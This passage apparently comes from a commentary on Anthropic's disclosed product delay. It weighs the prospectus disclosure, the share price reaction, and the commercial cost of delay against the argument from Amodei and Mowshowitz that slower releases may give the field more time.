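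Outsiders can check a missed launch more easily than a missed training date. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule. Its author still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors approved, but they evidently didn't consider a six-week delay a disaster.

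A long product delay can also set back research, because sales help pay for computing power and a company that keeps missing launches may lose the staff and money it needs to train the next model. Amodei also argues that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still too low to justify that acceleration. If new releases push rivals to hurry, a delay could give everyone slightly more time, a benefit that the formula leaves out.

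The fear of losing to China is mainly about research. If an American company withholds a companion app for eight weeks, a Chinese developer may gain some of its customers. The delay gives that developer little technical advantage if the American company's researchers keep working.
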